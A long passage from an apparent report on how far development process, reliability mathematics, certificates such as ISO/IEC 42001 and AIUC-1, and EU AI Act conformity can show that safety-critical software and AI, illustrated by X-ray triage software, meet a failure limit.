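But competent engineers have also been wrong. Littlewood's example is Ariane 5, the European rocket that destroyed itself on its first flight in 1996 because of a software error.

Graydon and Holloway think the argument from aviation's record is weak even without such cases. Developers who follow the standard may write safe software because they are careful, not because of the standard. Some participants in a workshop they organised believed that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Nobody has measured the correlation between following a standard and safety either, which would be hard because serious failures are rare, standards are revised and some assessors are more lenient than others. McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers the link between standards and accidents impossible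 to demonstrate in practice, because management, tools and the engineers' skill also affect the outcome.

It also matters how a standard works, if it does. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a standard might catch mistakes, teach developers good habits, keep incompetent firms out of the market, or let certifiers force improvements. If DO-178 works mainly in the last two ways, a maker of X-ray software gains little by copying its documents, because the hospital has no aviation inspectors to stop a weak firm from selling.

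The record also does not by itself show that the software is safe, because DO-178C takes the software's requirements as given and covers only whether the software meets them. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after an automatic function responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. The software apparently met its requirements, so the crashes are not evidence against DO-178C as a check on correctness, but they show that software can conform to the standard and still contribute to a disaster.

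### Measuring the link

A few studies have tried to measure what a good development process achieves. At Motorola in the 1990s, quality relative to program size roughly doubled with each step up the five-level Capability Maturity Model, though the projects had assessed their own levels.

*Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2012) examines whether better processes remove only the easy defects and leave the dangerous ones. It analyses 7,545 defects from projects at a large software firm and finds that a higher process level made severe defects significantly less likely. This is probably the most encouraging result for process evidence, although it comes from a single company.

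A study of software on Lockheed's C-130J, a military transport aircraft, was less favourable to certification. The defence company QinetiQ reported that static analysis, which examines code without running it, had found serious errors in code certified to DO-178B Level A. It found no statistically significant difference in remaining errors between Level A and Level B code. The programming language made a much larger difference, with code in C having about a hundred times the error rate of code in SPARK, a language designed to make verification easier.

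Dewi Daniels, who had worked on the static analysis, disputed this in a mailing-list discussion, *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019). He said time pressure had forced his team to analyse the code before anyone had tested it, so the results could not show whether the DO-178B process worked. Another participant asked whether that was true of all the code or only the parts Daniels had seen.

All three studies counted defects, and a defect count doesn't translate directly into a failure rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Bishop and Bloomfield found a way to get at least an upper limit. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate $\phi$, and developers remove it for good the first time it does so. The chance that it is still there after time $t$ is $e^{-\phi t}$, so it adds $\phi e^{-\phi t}$ to the expected failure rate. That quantity is largest when $\phi = 1/t$, because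 a fault with a higher rate would probably have shown itself already and one with a lower rate does less harm. For $N$ faults, the expected failure rate is therefore

$$\lambda \le \frac{N}{e\,t}$$

If the maker's past projects suggest that a program started with 10 faults, then after 10,000 hours of use its expected failure rate is at most about one failure per 2,700 hours. The estimate of 10 faults comes from process evidence, but the calculation also needs the 10,000 hours of use.

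### The probability of perfection

Process evidence is best defended as evidence that software is free of faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue that reviews, proofs and careful tests all aim to leave no faults. Such evidence may justify some confidence that the software is perfect, but it doesn't specifically show whether faulty software fails once in 1,000 demands or once in 10,000. An assessor should therefore use it to set a probability of perfection, the probability that the software has no fault that could ever cause a failure of the kind in question.

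Call this probability $P$, and let $q$ be the chance of failure on each demand if the software does have a fault. The chance that it survives $n$ independent demands is

$$P + (1-P)(1-q)^n$$

The second term shrinks as $n$ grows, but the first does not, so the approach is attractive for systems with long lives. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) considers a system that will face 10,000 demands in its life. An assessor who wants to be 90% sure that it will never fail could try to show that it fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 failure-free tests by the usual formula. A 90% probability of perfection would give the same assurance.

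Like a proof, a claim that a system is perfect holds at every hospital with the same range of films and the same required answers, whatever the mix of patients.

Failure-free use makes the prediction stronger. After $n$ demands without a failure, the chance of surviving $m$ more is

$$R = \frac{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{n+m}}{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{n}}$$

Nobody knows $q$, so Strigini and Povyakalo look for the value that gives the lowest $R$. Take $P = 0.9$ and $m = 10n$, and write $x$ for $(1-q)^n$, the chance that faulty software would have got through the first $n$ demands. Then

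$$R = \frac{9 + x^{11}}{9 + x}$$

$R$ is close to 1 when $x$ is close to 0, because faulty software would almost certainly have failed by now, so the software being assessed is almost certainly perfect. $R$ is also close to 1 when $x$ is close to 1, because even faulty software then hardly ever fails. $R$ is lowest, at about 0.93, when $x \approx 0.78$. In this worst case, faulty software has a 78% chance of handling the first $n$ demands without failing, but only about an 8% chance of doing the same for the next $10n$. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading belief over many values of $q$ cannot give a lower $R$.

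An assessor who has only the operating record and finds every failure rate equally plausible gets just the earlier 1 in 11, or about 0.09. The table gives the same calculations for other starting points. All the rows assume $n$ demands without a failure, and all except the first are worst cases.

| Probability of perfection before use | Chance of surviving $n$ more demands | Chance of surviving $10n$ more | Chance of never failing |
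|---|---|---|---|
| None, every failure rate equally plausible | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.99 |

The assumption behind the first row is less cautious than it looks. An assessor who thinks that every probability of failure from 0 to 1 is equally likely expects the software to fail half the time, which seems pessimistic. But a few successes rule out most of that range, so the assessor's confidence then grows too fast. Strigini and Povyakalo call this caution "deceptive". A worst-case calculation that assigns no probability to perfection would provide no guarantee.

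Most of the 0.93 also comes from the assessor's initial confidence. An assessor who gives the software a 90% probability of perfection already gives it at least a 90% chance of surviving any number of demands, and $n$ successes add less than three percentage points. The operating record is useful mainly in case the software is faulty. Software with a fault that caused a failure on 1% of flights would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of completing 1,000 test flights without failing.

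Rushby and colleagues use this to explain how aircraft certification can work. Test flights before certification might number 1,000, while all the aircraft of one type may make a hundred million flights or more. The test flights alone could not support a prediction over that many flights, but regulators initially need only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a prediction for the next six months and a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues call this process "bootstrapping", and they contend that theirs is the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in industries like aviation.

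### Where the 90% comes from

The weak point is the value of $P$. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to support it. An organisation could point to a series of similar products from the same process, none of which had a fault, or it could estimate how many faults there were before verification and what share of faults its checks usually catch. Both methods need data on past products, so Littlewood's first objection applies here too. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that such data isn't widely available, and think the method may for now suit organisations that collect their own.

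The data it needs are at least simpler than failure rates. If past products are like random draws from what the process produces, the formula for failure-free tests also applies to them, with each product as one trial. To support $P = 0.9$ at 95% confidence, an organisation would need 29 comparable products, all free of faults. But nobody can be certain that a product is free of faults, only that it has run for a long time without showing one. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore let the assessor replace "no faults" with "a very small chance of failure", which still gives useful predictions if the chance is small enough.

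Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers directly for estimates. For example, of 100 systems that had met a certain group of seven DO-178C objectives, how many would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements? Experts' answers would be better than nothing, but Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well mainly when they get quick and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. A certifier may wait twenty years to learn whether an estimate was right.

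### Components already known to err

A single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as a strength, because when supposedly faultless software fails, engineers normally withdraw it, find the fault and start a new argument for the repaired version. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, restricts the approach to systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect". The method therefore seems unusable for a learned component. The X-ray product that Schalekamp and colleagues tested, for example, is known to miss urgent films, so it cannot be perfect however well its development is documented.

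An assessor might fall back on a claim of near-perfection, for example that the records justify 90% confidence that a new network misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 urgent films. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the worst case for beliefs of this kind after any number of successes and failures. If the assessor states only this one belief, a single miss removes any guaranteed chance of getting the next film right, because in the worst case the 90% referred to a miss rate of exactly zero, which the miss has ruled out. A useful guarantee requires more detailed beliefs, such as how likely the miss rate is to lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and it is hard to see how review minutes could support them.

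The hospital doesn't need a probability of perfection, because its limit is loose enough to test directly. Engineers who want a learned component to fail less than once in a hundred million hours are much worse off, because they can't test for that long or argue that the component might be perfect.

They can still apply the method to a simpler part beside it. Littlewood describes a complex main system with a simple backup, as at Sizewell B, where a hard-wired system stood behind 100,000 lines of code. If the main system fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, and the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, then both fail together on at most about

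$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

of demands, even if an imperfect backup always fails exactly when the main system does. The multiplication assumes that a failure of the main system tells the assessor nothing about whether the backup has a fault. Littlewood considers this much more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently, since both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

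In the hospital, the timer could be the backup. Suppose the network fails to flag 8 in 1,000 urgent films, and process evidence makes an assessor 99% confident that the timer, a short piece of ordinary code, moves every film to the front of the queue after four hours. Then at most about 8 in 100,000 urgent films would be both unflagged and left in the queue beyond four hours. The network would still miss 8 in 1,000, but the assessor would have evidence that a miss is unlikely to leave a film in the queue longer than that.

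### Process standards for machine learning

Several bodies have adapted process standards to learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has an approach called "learning assurance", which extends the usual development process with steps for managing data, training the model, and verifying both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft. Researchers at the University of York produced AMLAS, a six-stage method that runs from defining the component's role in the system's safety to deploying it. Each stage produces evidence for a safety case. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the safety standards for road vehicles to AI.

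The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the evidence that an aircraft certifier would need at a minimum. It covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, which would include most X-ray software. Among other things, the developer must show that:

- the requirements describe the conditions of use
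- the data are accurate, complete and representative of those conditions
- the trained model performs well enough on data it has not seen, and tolerates small disturbances
- it still does so after conversion into the form that runs in the product

The last item is easy to overlook. Engineers often remove parts of a trained network or simplify its calculations so that it runs on smaller hardware, and the result is not exactly the network they tested.

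Much of this list supports testing. A developer of conventional software can argue that the code meets its requirements because somebody checked each step from the requirements to the code. But Agogino and colleagues say that developers of a neural network can determine its performance on new inputs only by measuring it. The process evidence supports that measurement by showing that the test films were representative and correctly labelled. The report expressly leaves open how much evidence a given degree of danger would require.

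The FAA's *New ATM Requirement* (2024), a presentation on certifying AI for air traffic management, was also cautious. It limited the first version of its framework to uses with low safety risk. One of its conditions for any use of machine learning was that wrong predictions should have only minor consequences.

It is still an open question whether good process leads to good systems. A framework by Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gives assessors interview questions for everyone from managers to the people affected by a system. They tried it on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The trials found specific problems in both systems, and the six experts they interviewed were broadly favourable. But they treat the idea that better process leads to better outcomes as a widely accepted premise rather than something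 they have shown, and they say that testing it rigorously would require following systems in different fields over time.

### Where tracing breaks down

Tracing is the part of DO-178 that is hardest to apply to AI systems. In the queue software, an assessor can trace the four-hour rule to particular lines of code. The requirement "flag collapsed lungs" leads to a collection of labelled films and then to millions of weights, no single one of which corresponds to the requirement. Agogino and colleagues explain that the training data take the place of the low-level requirements, and that for tasks such as perception there is no ready way to trace the data to the higher-level requirements. The FAA presentation describes the same gap, and another between the parts of an algorithm and its outputs.

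Rules about test coverage also lose their meaning for neural networks. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and it has few branches. A handful of chest X-rays can exercise every branch, whether or not the network has learned to recognise a collapsed lung.

Developers can still trace requirements to data. If the hospital needs the software to find small nodules half hidden behind the heart, the records should show how many films of such nodules the maker used in training and testing. If the tests included none, that would be a serious warning, because nobody would have measured the miss rate for those patients. Finding 2,000 in the training data would be less informative, because a network trained on them could still do badly on the next one. Data records are therefore more useful for finding gaps than for showing that the software works.

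Agogino and colleagues also note that the usual measures of a model's performance are hard to relate to safety objectives. For example, an average error rate over all chest X-rays counts a missed collapsed lung the same as a missed old rib fracture.

### What only the records can show

Some facts about a product can't be reliably determined from its behaviour. The most important is whether the test films were new to the network. Suppose the software misses 8 in 1,000 urgent films from new patients, but none of the films it was trained on. If 90% of the test films had also been in the training set, the measured miss rate would be 0.8 in 1,000, and the software would appear to meet the hospital's limit. Statistical methods can sometimes suggest that a network was trained on a particular film, but they cannot establish that it wasn't.

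Such leaks can happen by accident. A maker may randomly divide a collection of X-rays by image instead of by patient, so that one of a patient's three X-rays ends up in the test set and the other two in the training set. An assessor could find the overlap in minutes by comparing lists of coded patient identifiers for the two sets. Agogino and colleagues want developers to confirm that the training process did not access the test data, and to be able to trace every set back to the undivided collection. In its plan, the FAA considers a third separate set for demonstrating compliance, and suggests recording the datasets and the trained parameters as controlled items, so that nobody can change them unnoticed.

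A hospital doesn't need such records for a test on films it collects after delivery. But hospitals often have to rely on the maker's own test, at least when they decide what to buy. Both hospitals in the thought experiment could read the same published miss rate, but only the one with the records could check whether the test behind it was fair.

Records can also show where the labels came from. A film may be labeled "not urgent" because two radiologists read it and agreed, or because a program found no alarming words in an old report. If the labels are wrong, the software may be marked correct for repeating the mistakes.

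The film lists would show that the network had not been trained on the test films, but only a log of every test run would show how many versions the maker had tested on them before choosing one to release.

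## What management certificates and legal conformity can show

Hospitals rarely see a maker's film lists or test logs. They are more likely to receive a certificate from an auditor who has looked at the maker's procedures, or to see a CE mark, which is the maker's declaration that its product meets European law. Either can be genuine and up to date even if the software misses far more than 1 in 1,000 urgent films.

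### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from. The organisation decides which controls apply and must justify leaving out the rest.

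One control on testing requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate its systems and what criteria it will use, but the standard doesn't supply the criteria. A maker of X-ray software could decide that missing 15 in 1,000 urgent films is acceptable, test its product carefully against that limit and still conform to the standard.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to an organisation rather than to any product, and the auditor can complete the entire audit without running the software.

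The audit has two stages. In the first, according to *Module 5* of startiso's course on the standard, the auditor reads documents, interviews managers and plans what to sample. In the second, the auditor examines a sample of records and talks to staff to check whether they follow the procedures. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

An auditor who checks only a sample of records can easily miss lapses. Suppose the maker's procedure says that a doctor must review every complaint about a missed finding. The maker has had 200 such complaints, and 10 of them went unreviewed. If the auditor picks 15 complaints at random, there is about a 45% chance that none of those 10 will be among them.

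Each certificate also has a scope statement that limits it to certain activities, sites or services. Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four of its AI services, so customers of its other AI services could not rely on it. An X-ray company's certificate might cover the office that writes the software but not the contractor that labels the films. Anthropic announced a certificate in January 2025, and companies that mainly use AI can hold one too, as the accounting firm KPMG (2026) does.

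National accreditation bodies check the auditors. The American body, ANAB, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an auditing firm that gained accreditation in May 2025. BSI, a British certifier, has accreditation from American, Dutch and British bodies, according to its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that an American accounting firm also gained accreditation in July 2026.

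### What could be true of a certified X-ray maker

The table lists some invented facts about a certified maker and its software.

| Fact | Can the certificate stay valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses 8 in 1,000 urgent films | Yes | The maker's own limit may be 15 in 1,000 |
| It misses 16 in 1,000 among patients X-rayed sitting down, and nobody has measured this | Yes | The maker's procedures may not call for separate figures |
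| The latest version misses twice as many as the one before | Yes | Staff may have followed the procedure for approving changes |
| Hospitals reported 12 missed collapsed lungs, and staff reviewed all 12 | Yes | The maker has to deal with problems, and it did |
| Hospitals reported 12 missed collapsed lungs, and staff ignored them | Until an auditor finds out | The auditor may not sample those reports |
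| The maker has no way of handling such reports | No | The standard requires one |

The first three facts are about the software, and the certificate would be just as valid if they were false. A maker whose software missed 0.5 in 1,000 urgent films would receive the same certificate. The last three facts are about how the maker behaves, and the certificate provides some evidence for them. A hospital has reason to prefer a maker that investigates missed cases, because that maker is more likely to find the cause and warn other customers.

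The certificate could still be indirect evidence about the miss rate if makers of good software hold one more often than makers of poor software. Suppose 60% of good makers and 50% of poor ones are certified. A hospital that thought a maker equally likely to be good or poor should be about 55% confident that the maker is good after learning that it is certified. If instead 40% of good makers and 60% of poor ones are certified, the hospital's confidence should fall to 40%. Nobody has published such percentages for ISO/IEC 42001, so the nearest evidence comes from older schemes.

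### The Fraunhofer catalogue

Some schemes examine the product as well. In 2021, Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, published a catalogue for assessing individual AI applications, which appeared in English as *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023). It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The five parts of the reliability dimension cover performance in ordinary cases, robustness to disturbances, catching the model's errors, estimating uncertainty and coping with change over time.

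For each dimension, the assessor first considers how much harm a failure could do. The assessor then analyses the risks, sets objectives and criteria for meeting them, records what the developers have done, and judges whether that is enough. Suitable criteria depend on the application, so the catalogue doesn't impose any. For the X-ray software, the criterion could be the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000.

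Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, took a small system through the whole procedure. The system recognises emotions for RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to whether the viewer's face, captured by a webcam, seems angry, afraid, calm or surprised. The original software was no longer in development, so they rebuilt its network as closely as they could and assessed the copy.

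The copy failed. It was right about 54% of the time, which had seemed tolerable, but further tests showed that its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, compared with 25% for blind guessing among four emotions. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its confidence over the possible answers, was 1.38, close to the maximum of $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$ for four answers. The training data also did not record people's age, sex or race, so nobody could check whether the network worked equally well across these groups.

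Autischer and colleagues then built a larger network, added a third collection of faces and labelled the images by age, sex and race. The new network got 68.2% of its test images right, above the 60% target, and its average confidence rose to 78.7%. They concluded that it met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness, the only two dimensions they assessed.

The network's remaining weakness was with faces in the over-70 group, where it was right only 45.6% of the time, compared with more than 68% for younger people. Autischer and colleagues could not find more training images of old people, and did not expect many old visitors to the installation. They say developers would have to fix this before certification for other uses. Hospital use would be one example, since many patients are over 70.

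The rise in confidence is also weak evidence of reliability. A well-calibrated network that was right 68% of the time would be about 68% confident on average. If both averages come from the same images, the new network is overconfident by about ten points, whereas the old one was underconfident by a wider margin. An assessor who looked only for higher confidence would count this change as a success.

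The exercise still produced evidence that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit might never produce. Readers can see how often the network is wrong and for whom it works badly, and can reject it on those grounds. But the people who built the system also assessed it, and the network certified as reliable misreads nearly one face in three, which may be good enough for an art installation.

### AIUC-1 and SOC 2 for agents

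Buyers of AI agents have a newer scheme, AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. It assesses a particular agent in six areas, one of which is reliability. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, written for an auditing firm that offers the certificate, describes four steps:

1. AIUC and the vendor look for gaps in the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards.
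2. The vendor fills the gaps with AIUC's help.
3. AIUC tests the agent for problems such as invented facts, leaked data, unsafe use of tools and obedience to instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.
4. An outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

Sigman puts the usual time at four to eight weeks. A certificate lasts a year, but according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, it stays valid only if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. This is an advantage over a yearly audit of procedures because vendors often change the model behind an agent. However, an agent may still change the day after a test.

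Certification tests can reveal weaknesses, but even a large number of them can't provide a failure rate for a customer's own work. KPMG's certified platform, aIQ Capture, went through more than 900 tests. Passing them all would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 300 at 95% confidence if they were random samples of ordinary work. But they cover many different kinds of failure, and some are deliberate attacks. An attack that works on 1 attempt in 100 might come up every day or never, depending on who uses the agent.

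In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. Vendors can also satisfy some safety and society controls with documents alone. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which model versions and tools the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also worries about conflicts of interest, because AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents.

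In October 2026 AIUC began working with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, which is responsible for an older examination called SOC 2. In this examination, an accountant reports on a company's controls over its information systems, such as who can access customers' data. A "Type 2" report covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. The AICPA was also consulting that month on proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026).

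AICPA and AIUC call their joint offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines two existing schemes, SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other. SOC 2 might show that only authorised staff can change an agent's settings, and AIUC-1 might show that the agent resisted certain attacks with its present settings. Some vendors, such as Fieldguide (2026), which sells agents to auditors, hold both and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Of the three, only AIUC-1 involves testing the agent, and only some of its tests are about wrong answers, so a buyer should not treat the three badges as independent confirmations that the agent gets its work right.

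### Conformity under the EU AI Act

Certificates like these are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes conformity a legal condition of sale for "high-risk" systems. Some high-risk systems are stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Others are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under existing safety law. X-ray triage software is normally in the second group because it is a medical device.

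The Act lets the makers of most stand-alone systems do their own assessment. The maker checks its management system and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Makers of biometric systems can do this only if they have applied the official standards in full. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. The notified body that already examines the X-ray software under medical-device law would also check it against the AI requirements.

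None of these duties applies yet. Parliament and the member states postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists medical devices among those products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that compliance was harder than expected because standards were late and countries had been slow to set up assessment arrangements. The regulation also allows the European Commission to drop particular AI requirements for products whose own safety law protects people equally well, so the X-ray maker may have fewer duties by the time they take effect.

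A CE mark on X-ray software in late 2026 means the maker has declared that it complies with medical-device law. That law requires clinical evidence, but the CE-marked product that Basar and colleagues tested still missed many partial lung collapses.

### What the Act demands on accuracy

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The system must also cope as well as possible with errors and faults, and resist attempts to manipulate it. The article gives no figure for accuracy, and neither do the expert group's 2019 guidelines.

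Article 9 requires the maker to choose measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them before sale. The maker must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and explain how it was measured.

This would give a hospital information that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not. Suppose the instructions list a detection rate of 98.5% for urgent findings at the software's default setting, which means 15 misses in 1,000. A notified body might accept this rate as appropriate for software that only changes the order of the queue, and the sale would then be lawful. But the hospital could see from the rate that the product doesn't meet the hospital's own limit. If the listed rate were 99.95%, the hospital would still need to know how many urgent films the maker had tested and where they came from. The random sampling that Nessler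 and colleagues wanted did not become a requirement.

Article 17 adds a duty to run a documented quality management system covering design, testing, data, risk management, the reporting of serious incidents, and monitoring after sale. This resembles ISO/IEC 42001, but an organisation can use that standard to manage whatever risks matter to its own objectives, whereas the Act's purpose is to protect people's health, safety and rights.

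### How a standard creates a presumption

The Act leaves the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard, and national members and other interested parties comment on a draft. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the published standard reflects the law accurately. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, and makers who follow the standard get a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that they don't.

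A presumption is a rule about who has to prove what. It means a maker doesn't have to justify its methods from scratch, but it doesn't make the software less likely to miss a collapsed lung.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work on standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that got a favourable response at the comment stage could skip the formal vote, and the committee would address the comments in the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary.

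EN 18286, the first standard to appear, sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. In May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft out for comment, as was *prEN 18282*, a cybersecurity standard planned for publication in January 2027.

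The first presumption available under the Act concerns the maker's management. An X-ray company that follows EN 18286 will be presumed to have the procedures that Article 17 requires, including those for testing, but not to have accurate software. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a company this presumption, because the Commission has not made that standard a harmonised one.

### Whether certified organisations perform better

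ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, is much older than its AI counterpart, and more than a million organisations are certified to it. David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster.

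Iñaki Heras and colleagues (2002) compared 400 certified Spanish companies with 400 uncertified ones over several years. The certified companies performed better, but they had already done so before certification and did not improve afterwards. Apparently, stronger companies were more likely to seek the certificate. It could therefore help a buyer identify better companies, though it would disappoint a manager who hoped certification would improve their own.

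However, both studies measured commercial success. A company can grow because large customers insist on the certificate, whatever the quality of its products, so neither result shows that certified makers sell products with fewer faults, which is what the hospital would need to know.

Website privacy seals provide the clearest case of certified organizations being less trustworthy than uncertified ones. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from the company TRUSTe, which meant that they had an acceptable privacy policy and said they followed it. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared lists of certified sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically checked websites for spam, unwanted software and similar problems. By that measure, about 2.5% of uncertified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal. Sites with a seal from a stricter rival,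 BBBOnline, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

Edelman attributed this to adverse selection. A dubious site gains much more from a seal than a well-known shop that customers already trust, so if the seal is easy to get, dubious sites will be the most eager to get it. SiteAdvisor's checks went beyond privacy, so a site could fail them without breaking the seal's rules. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign that the site was safe, so it misled them.

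TRUSTe's checks were also weaker than it had advertised. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had skipped its promised annual review in more than 1,000 cases, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle.

Legal conformity has failed in a similar way. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the quality system of the French breast-implant maker PIP under EU medical-device law. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP had secretly been filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 without inspecting its business records or ordering an inspection of the implants. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to do either unless there were signs that a device might not meet the requirements. EU law now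 requires unannounced visits and tests of samples.

These cases suggest that a certificate is more informative if the scheme is hard to pass and someone examines the product. They don't show whether ISO/IEC 42001 is more like ISO 9001 or the TRUSTe seal. An accredited audit takes far more effort than writing a privacy policy, which should deter some makers of poor products. On the other hand, an unknown X-ray company has more to gain from a certificate than a famous company does.

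### A floor and someone responsible

Defenders of management certificates and conformity rules can reply that these are supposed to set a minimum standard and make someone responsible for what happens, so it is unfair to judge them as measurements of reliability.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets a real but low minimum for a maker's procedures. A maker with no test procedure, no records of its data and no way to handle complaints cannot honestly obtain a certificate, and a hospital is better off without that maker's software. Minimum requirements can help even without an outside assessor. The art installation's first network failed the Fraunhofer assessment partly because nobody could say how well it worked for different groups of people, and its developers had to find out. But requirements for procedures don't limit the miss rate, so a hospital that needs a limit has to set one itself.

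A minimum standard also needs someone to remove those who fail to meet it. In the 1990s the American chemical industry ran a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside audits or penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that its members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it.

The case that legal conformity establishes responsibility is stronger. Under the AI Act, a named company will have to sign the declaration of conformity, state the accuracy of its software, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. Breaking these rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The fines give the maker a reason to test properly before it publishes an accuracy figure in the instructions. The hospital can also write that figure into its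 contract and demand a repair or a refund if the software performs worse.

However, responsibility works only if someone notices the failures. PIP's founder went to prison, but only after hundreds of thousands of women had received the company's implants. If X-ray software signs off films by itself when it classifies them as normal, the hospital may learn of a missed nodule only when the patient comes back with cancer, and by then it may no longer have a record of which software version read the film.

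## Assurance cases and the combining of evidence

By the time a hospital decides whether to buy the X-ray software, it may have a trial on 300 films, a proof about the queue, the maker's film lists and a management certificate. Somebody has to work out whether these together justify believing that the software misses no more than 1 in 1,000 urgent films. An assurance case sets out that reasoning in writing. Its parts are:

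- a claim, which is a statement about the system that is either true or false
- the context, meaning the version, settings and surroundings that the claim covers
- evidence, which is what somebody has observed, such as a test result
- an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by way of several smaller claims
- defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might fail

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in the current wind. One defeater is that the air may be more turbulent higher up.

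*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) uses a puzzle of Bertrand Russell's to explain why defeaters matter. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true only by luck, because she never considered that the clock might have stopped. A hospital could also be right about its software only by luck, if it never considered what might make its belief false.

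### Claims instead of checklists

Many standards work as checklists. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software. According to Rushby, committees settled on them by holding meetings and revising earlier versions. Nobody has a good explanation of why they work, so engineers can't easily tell which ones to keep for a new technology.

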